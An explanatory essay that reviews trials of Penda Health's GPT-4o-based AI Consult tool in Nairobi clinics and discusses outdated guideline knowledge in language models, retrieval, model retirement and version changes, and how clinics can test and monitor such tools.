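Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, with more than 1,000 visits a day. Most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of academic training and a one-year internship and treats people of every age. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda's decision support developed. In 2019–20 Penda built decision trees for some common conditions into its record system. Within a year, adherence to national guidelines rose from 40% to over 90%, although Penda was making other improvements at the same time. But the trees were too narrow for the variety of problems that clinical officers faced. In February 2024 Penda added a language model that officers could consult by clicking a button, but they used it in only about 60% of visits.

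The next version, AI Consult, needed no click. Whenever an officer filled in an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, and moved to another, the record system sent the notes so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o. It also sent fixed instructions that described Penda's clinics, summarized the relevant guidelines and gave examples of minor and serious problems. The model returned a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green appeared as a tick, and yellow as a bell that the officer could open or ignore. Red opened a pop-up that officers had to acknowledge, though they could still keep their original decision.

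From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the officers in each of 15 clinics. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits. For officers without the tool, the model recorded its warnings but did not display them. A panel of 108 physicians then looked for errors in the notes of 5,666 visits, without knowing which officers had the tool.

Korom and colleagues report how far errors fell and how many visits it took to prevent one. The error rates follow from those two figures. For diagnosis, one error prevented in every 18.1 visits is a drop of 5.5 percentage points, and a drop of 5.5 points is a 16% reduction only if the original rate was about 35%. The same calculation gives these rates for March and April:

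| Visits with an error in | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% |

The physicians judged written notes, and the tool encouraged officers to write longer ones, so part of the improvement may be in the records rather than the care. Physicians who rated the same visit also often disagreed. Their agreement on whether there was an error scored between 0.22 and 0.29, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This should not favour either group, but it makes the absolute error rates doubtful.

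OpenAI had an interest in the outcome. It paid for the study, took part in the analysis and selected the physicians, and several of the researchers worked there. The researchers also had GPT-4.1 rate the visits. Its ratings showed a 21.5% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 12.7% in the physicians' ratings. The researchers suggest that a language model may overrate notes that officers have revised in response to another language model.

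### How officers learned to respond

In February, officers with the tool made only 4.3% fewer treatment errors than the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Penda found that 35–40% of visits in both groups at first ended with a red warning unresolved, so officers who could see the warnings were acting on few of them.

Penda then appointed respected colleagues as coaches, discussed real cases in training sessions and showed officers how they ranked against their peers. The share of visits left in red fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the rest. Faster responses may also have contributed to the drop. The tool had slowed down as more officers used it, and engineers cut its average response time to under three seconds during the same period.

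Officers with the tool also began to avoid some mistakes before any warning appeared. The share of their visits in which the tool's first response was red fell from 45% to 35%, but held steady in the other group. This is the opposite of the loss of skill reported among Polish colonoscopists, although Penda did not test whether officers kept the improvement without the tool.

Errors were most common when the final colour was red, but an officer who took green as approval would still have missed many. Physicians found a diagnostic error in 46% of visits where the final colour for diagnosis was red, 35% where it was yellow and 21% where it was green. For treatment, the figures were 68%, 54% and 34%.

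Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI Consult group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better. The difference was not statistically significant, and Penda had reached fewer than 40% of patients. Staff filed 12 safety reports during the study, and reviewers found none in which the tool's advice had caused harm. One report concerned an infant who had vomiting, fever and low oxygen, and who died. The tool had produced several red warnings recommending oxygen, but it is unclear whether the officer saw them, because pop-ups did not appear reliably in the first weeks.

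### A trial that measured patients' health

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a second trial at Penda, which began four days after the first study ended. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult, which now ran on the May 2025 release of GPT-4o. They followed patients for 14 days and counted treatment failures, such as symptoms that brought the patient back, unplanned emergency care or a missed diagnosis. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the trial's design or analysis.

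Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between officers and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the margin of error ranged from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the difference because the groups had such different mixes of clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI Consult group and 9% in the other group.

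The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. The results make a benefit that large unlikely, but they fit anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. As in the first study, experts gave higher ratings to the notes, diagnoses and treatment plans of officers who had the tool. Most patients in primary care recover even after a mediocre consultation, so better decisions may change few outcomes within two weeks. The control group may also have performed unusually well, since many of its officers had probably used AI Consult in the first study.

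A trial's average results may not reveal rare benefits. Michigan Public (2026) describes an officer in Nairobi who heard an unusual sound in an infant's heart and credits the tool with prompting a referral. A specialist confirmed a heart defect. One case cannot establish how often this happens, but a trial of this size would be unlikely to detect such cases.

Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 of the red warnings. They considered 918 mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 42 unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed 195 warnings fully and 573 partly, and ignored 232. The reviewers thought the officer's choice was unjustified in 716 cases. These officers were passing over mostly good advice, whereas doctors who override drug-interaction alerts are often right to do so. The trial added no incentives to use the tool, which may help explain why officers did not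 follow its advice more often.

### What Penda has to maintain

GPT-4o cost about four cents per patient in the trial. At Penda's 400,000 visits a year, that comes to about $16,000, not including pay for the people who keep the tool working.

Much of the upkeep consists of revising the model's instructions. An early version gave red warnings for gaps in patients' histories that were real but too common to justify an interruption, so Penda relaxed the threshold. Clinical officers also complained that the tool recommended drugs they could not get, and asked for Kenyan guidance on meningitis, heart attacks and hypertensive emergencies. Penda can add such guidance without changing the model. The instructions are in effect a small knowledge base written in ordinary prose, and somebody has to update them when Kenyan guidelines change.

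Other faults came from the connection to the record system. In testing, the system treated acknowledging a red warning as leaving a field, so it checked the unfinished note and produced another red warning. During the later trial, a configuration error gave some officers in the control group access to the tool. Hospitals have found similar faults in their rule-based alerts, and using a language model does not prevent them.

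### Superseded guidance

A language model learns from text written over many years, in which old recommendations often outnumber new ones. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example from thyroid cancer. In 2025 an American guideline added that some patients with invasive or fast-growing disease may do best with immediate radiotherapy or drug treatment. A model relying on the 2024 version might recommend a whole-body scan first, delaying treatment.

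*Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) tested eight models on 512 questions for which a later review of the evidence had reached a different verdict. The models gave the outdated verdict 32–41% of the time (39% for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o). But random guessing among the three possible answers (supported, refuted or not enough information) would have picked the outdated one about 33% of the time. The result therefore shows that the models had learned these reviews poorly, but it is much weaker evidence that they had retained the old verdicts.

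A later test separates the two problems better. Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, wrote 721 questions about guidelines that had changed. Each question offered the current recommendation, the outdated one, two plausible wrong answers and "I don't know". GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 71% of the time, the outdated one 15% and one of the two wrong answers 3%, so most of its errors were advice that had once been correct.

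Models also did worse on newer guidelines, and their accuracy declined gradually instead of dropping at the date their training data ended. Guan and colleagues suggest this is because a new guideline appears in fewer documents than one cited for years. If so, a model could have seen a new guideline in training and still give the old advice, so a clinic could not rely on the training cutoff to tell which advice was current.

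### What retrieval repairs

The usual remedy is retrieval, in which software searches a collection of documents and gives the model relevant passages along with the question. The clinic can then update the documents without retraining the model. *The Impact of Access to Clinical Guidelines on LLM‐Based Treatment Recommendations* tested GPT-4 a few days after the World Health Organization published its 2024 guideline on hepatitis B. The researchers used only five invented patients, but to expose outdated knowledge they chose ones for whom the old and new guidelines recommended different treatment. Agreement with the new guideline rose from 51% to 91% when the model had access to it.

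That experiment supplied the right document, but in practice the software has to find it, and the results are less impressive. Guan and colleagues gave GPT-5 two sets of search tools. One raised its accuracy on current guidance from 79.7% to 85.3%, and the other lowered it to 76.6%. With GPT-4.1, neither set changed accuracy by much more than one point. In one failure, the software found the correct guideline, but a web search added conflicting documents. A clinic that uses retrieval therefore has to remove old documents as well as add new ones.

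A model can also misapply the correct passage. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, gave 14 models an old recommendation together with evidence from the updated guideline, and asked for the current recommendation. They used 1,709 real revisions and scored each answer in three ways:

| Share of answers that | Qwen3-4B, a small open model | GPT-5.6 Sol, the best model tested |
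|---|---|---|
| Recognized the change | 90.8% | 98.0% |
| Were clinically correct | 80.2% | 91.6% |
| Included the whole change | 58.5% | 77.9% |

An incomplete answer might mention a new treatment but leave out which patients should receive it. Some omissions were harmless. Two clinicians checked 300 of Qwen3-4B's answers and found 144 incomplete, of which 61 were clinically wrong. Telling the model to prioritize the new evidence reduced the share of answers that kept outdated content from 5.9% to 4.3%, but hardly changed how many included the whole revision.

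GPT-5 both extracted the revisions from the guidelines and graded the answers, so its mistakes could affect the results. The clinicians' check makes a large distortion unlikely, because they were only somewhat stricter than GPT-5. Even when given the right text, the best model made a clinically wrong recommendation about one time in twelve.

### When a supplier replaces the model

Doctors who already had a copy of QMR could presumably keep using it after its owners stopped selling it, but a clinic that uses a model through a supplier's servers has no copy. Under OpenAI's published lifecycle rules, a "deprecated" model keeps working until its shutdown date, after which the standard service rejects every request.

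By the time a trial of a model is published, the supplier may be about to withdraw the model. According to *When the Model Retires* (2026), the typical lifetime of a model has fallen from 18–24 months to 6–12. Anthropic retired all its Claude 3 models between October 2025 and April 2026, with 60 to 114 days' notice. OpenAI scheduled six models, including GPT-4, for shutdown on 23 October 2026. Clinical research is slower. The second Penda trial enrolled its last patient in July 2025, and the journal accepted the paper almost eleven months later, in June 2026.

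A new version of a model is usually better on average than the one it replaces, but it can get questions wrong that the old one got right. If the old model answers 900 of 1,000 test questions correctly and the new one 930, the new model may have corrected 60 answers and spoiled 30. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found this pattern in tests outside medicine. It also found that no single warning sign, such as low confidence on the new model's part, identified the spoiled answers in every kind of task.

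A new version of the model can also break the software around it. AI Consult relies on the model to return its colour, reason and action in a fixed format. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found in small programming tests that several versions of Claude broke format instructions that other versions had followed. If a new model did this at Penda, warnings might stop appearing even though the medical advice was sound. In the same tests, code from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every check one day and failed one the next, with no new version in between. The supplier may have changed something, or the model's output may have varied by chance.

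*Same Name, Moving Target* (Zhang, 2026), a letter about a review of language models in mental health care, points out that "GPT-4" covered several releases that behaved differently. Accuracy on a test of identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% between the March and June 2023 releases. A review that pools results for "GPT-4" may therefore not describe any model that a clinic can use.

Penda could use its shadow mode to test a replacement model, running it silently beside the old one and comparing their warnings, as long as it did so before the old model's shutdown date. Penda makes more than 8,000 model calls a day. If the warning colour differed in only 5% of them, a week's comparison would produce about 2,800 disagreements, and clinicians would have to decide which model was right in each.

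A clinic can avoid forced replacement by running an open model on its own computers, as *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark* suggests. The model will then stay the same until the clinic changes it, but its medical knowledge will go out of date, as MYCIN's did.

### Why free-text advice is harder to test

The Brigham's amiodarone rule depended on two yes-or-no questions, one about time on the drug and one about thyroid tests. Four test patients cover every combination of answers, and the correct result for each is either an alert or no alert. These tests check the rule's logic completely, though they can still miss a changed drug code.

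No set of cases does this for a language model, because clinicians can describe the same patient in countless ways, and a small change in wording may change the answer. Testers can only check a sample of cases. If a random sample of *n* cases contains no errors, the highest plausible error rate is roughly 3/*n*. At that rate, a sample with no errors would turn up about 5% of the time. A perfect score on 100 cases is therefore compatible with an error rate of 3%, which would mean errors in 30 visits a day at Penda. The calculation applies only to the version tested and to patients like those in the sample.

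Someone also has to judge each answer, and reviewers don't always agree. Penda's 2024 audit of the first version of its tool covered 100 random visits and found no unsafe advice in the 99 with adequate notes. The larger Kenyan study of that version, also using visits from 2024, found actively harmful advice in 7.8% of visits. At that rate, a sample of 99 would contain no harmful advice only about once in 3,000 attempts, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The reviewers probably had different standards.

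An answer can recommend the right action and still mislead. *Risk of Guideline Overselling and Certainty Inflation in GPT-5 Responses* raises the concern that models turn a guideline's cautious suggestions into firm advice. A test that checks only whether the answer names the right procedure would not detect the overstatement.

Language models can do some of the judging. In Penda's first study, GPT-4.1 and OpenAI's o3 agreed with physicians slightly more often than physicians agreed with one another. Using models as judges would make frequent testing affordable. But a supplier can change the judging model too, so a clinic would need to check its judgments against physicians' from time to time.

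### Using language models for upkeep

Language models might also do much of the work that made earlier systems so expensive to maintain. Reviewing Pittsburgh's 600 disease profiles at the original pace would have taken at least 25 person-years. If a model did the reading and drafted the changes, and an expert checked each profile in one day, the review would take 600 working days, or about two and a half person-years. One day is a guess, but even a week per profile would halve the original figure. DXplain's developers have suggested using language models for similar work.

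Models could also look for faults in alerts. Anyone who read the Brigham's lead-testing rule could have seen its stray conditions. A model could read all 201 active rules every night and flag anything odd, which would cost about $8 a night if each rule cost as much to process as a patient at Penda. The outdated amiodarone code would be harder to find, because the model would also need the current list of drug codes. Nobody has tested a model on the Brigham's faults, so it is unclear how many it would catch or how many false alarms it would raise.

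There is more evidence on handling guidelines. In the test by Zeng and colleagues, the model received an old recommendation and had to write the new one, which resembles updating a knowledge base. At GPT-5.6 Sol's rates, about 22 of 100 drafts would be incomplete, and at least some of those would be clinically wrong. A reviewer would not know which 22 and would have to check all 100 against the guideline. That may still be much faster than writing them from scratch.

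Omissions are the hardest errors to catch. A reviewer can check a doubtful sentence against the source, but has to read the whole source to notice that something is missing. In *Improving the Understandability of Clinical Guidelines*, GPT-4 rewrote guidelines in plainer language. The rewrites were slightly easier to read but changed the meaning of a minority of the content, mostly by leaving something out.

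A second model could do part of the checking. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Clinical Guideline Information Using Two Large Language Models*, had two models extract information from guidelines on genes and drug treatment, and repeatedly compared their answers for agreement. Suppose each model is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on 1% of items. If they have learned the same outdated advice, both could be wrong on as many as 10%, and their agreement would make the wrong answers look reliable.

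Official guidelines take a long time to revise. *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance* describes an update to a German-language cancer guideline that experts began in February 2024 and published in October 2025. Two months before publication, researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini-high draft updates from the 2021 version to compare with the experts' confidential work. Faster drafting would shorten only part of those 20 months, since the medical societies would still have to agree on what to recommend and take responsibility for it.

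### Use and monitoring in 2026

Language models are moving quickly into patient portals, discharge instructions and triage, according to *A Clinical Quality-Assurance Panel for Patient-Facing Black-Box Large Language Models in Healthcare*. The number of clinicians who rely on them for advice is much less certain. Penda's record system logs every response from AI Consult, but a doctor who consults a public chatbot on a phone may leave no trace in the hospital's records. The American hospital survey on predictive models does not provide this number, because it covered a different kind of software.

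Penda monitors its tool more closely than most alert systems are monitored. It tracks unresolved red warnings and safety reports, and it collects thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings from officers. In the first study, officers rated 12.5% of about 155,000 responses, and 94.5% of those ratings were positive. Like doctors' comments on the Brigham's alerts, these ratings are unlikely to reveal problems that the tool missed.

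*A Clinical Quality-Assurance Panel for Patient-Facing Black-Box Large Language Models in Healthcare* proposes asking a model the same multiple-choice questions at intervals to detect changes, much as laboratories test their machines with control samples. Fixed choices make two versions easy to compare, but they cannot cover everything a model might write in its own words. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* argues that monitoring each task separately, as hospitals do for sepsis models, works poorly for language models, and proposes monitoring broader capabilities instead. One check could then cover several uses of the same model, but it might miss a problem confined to one clinic or one group of patients.

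Suppliers can easily detect slow responses and failed requests, but they seldom learn what happened to the patient. OpenAI promises to notify affected customers before it retires a model, but the customers have to check for themselves whether the replacement gives the same advice.
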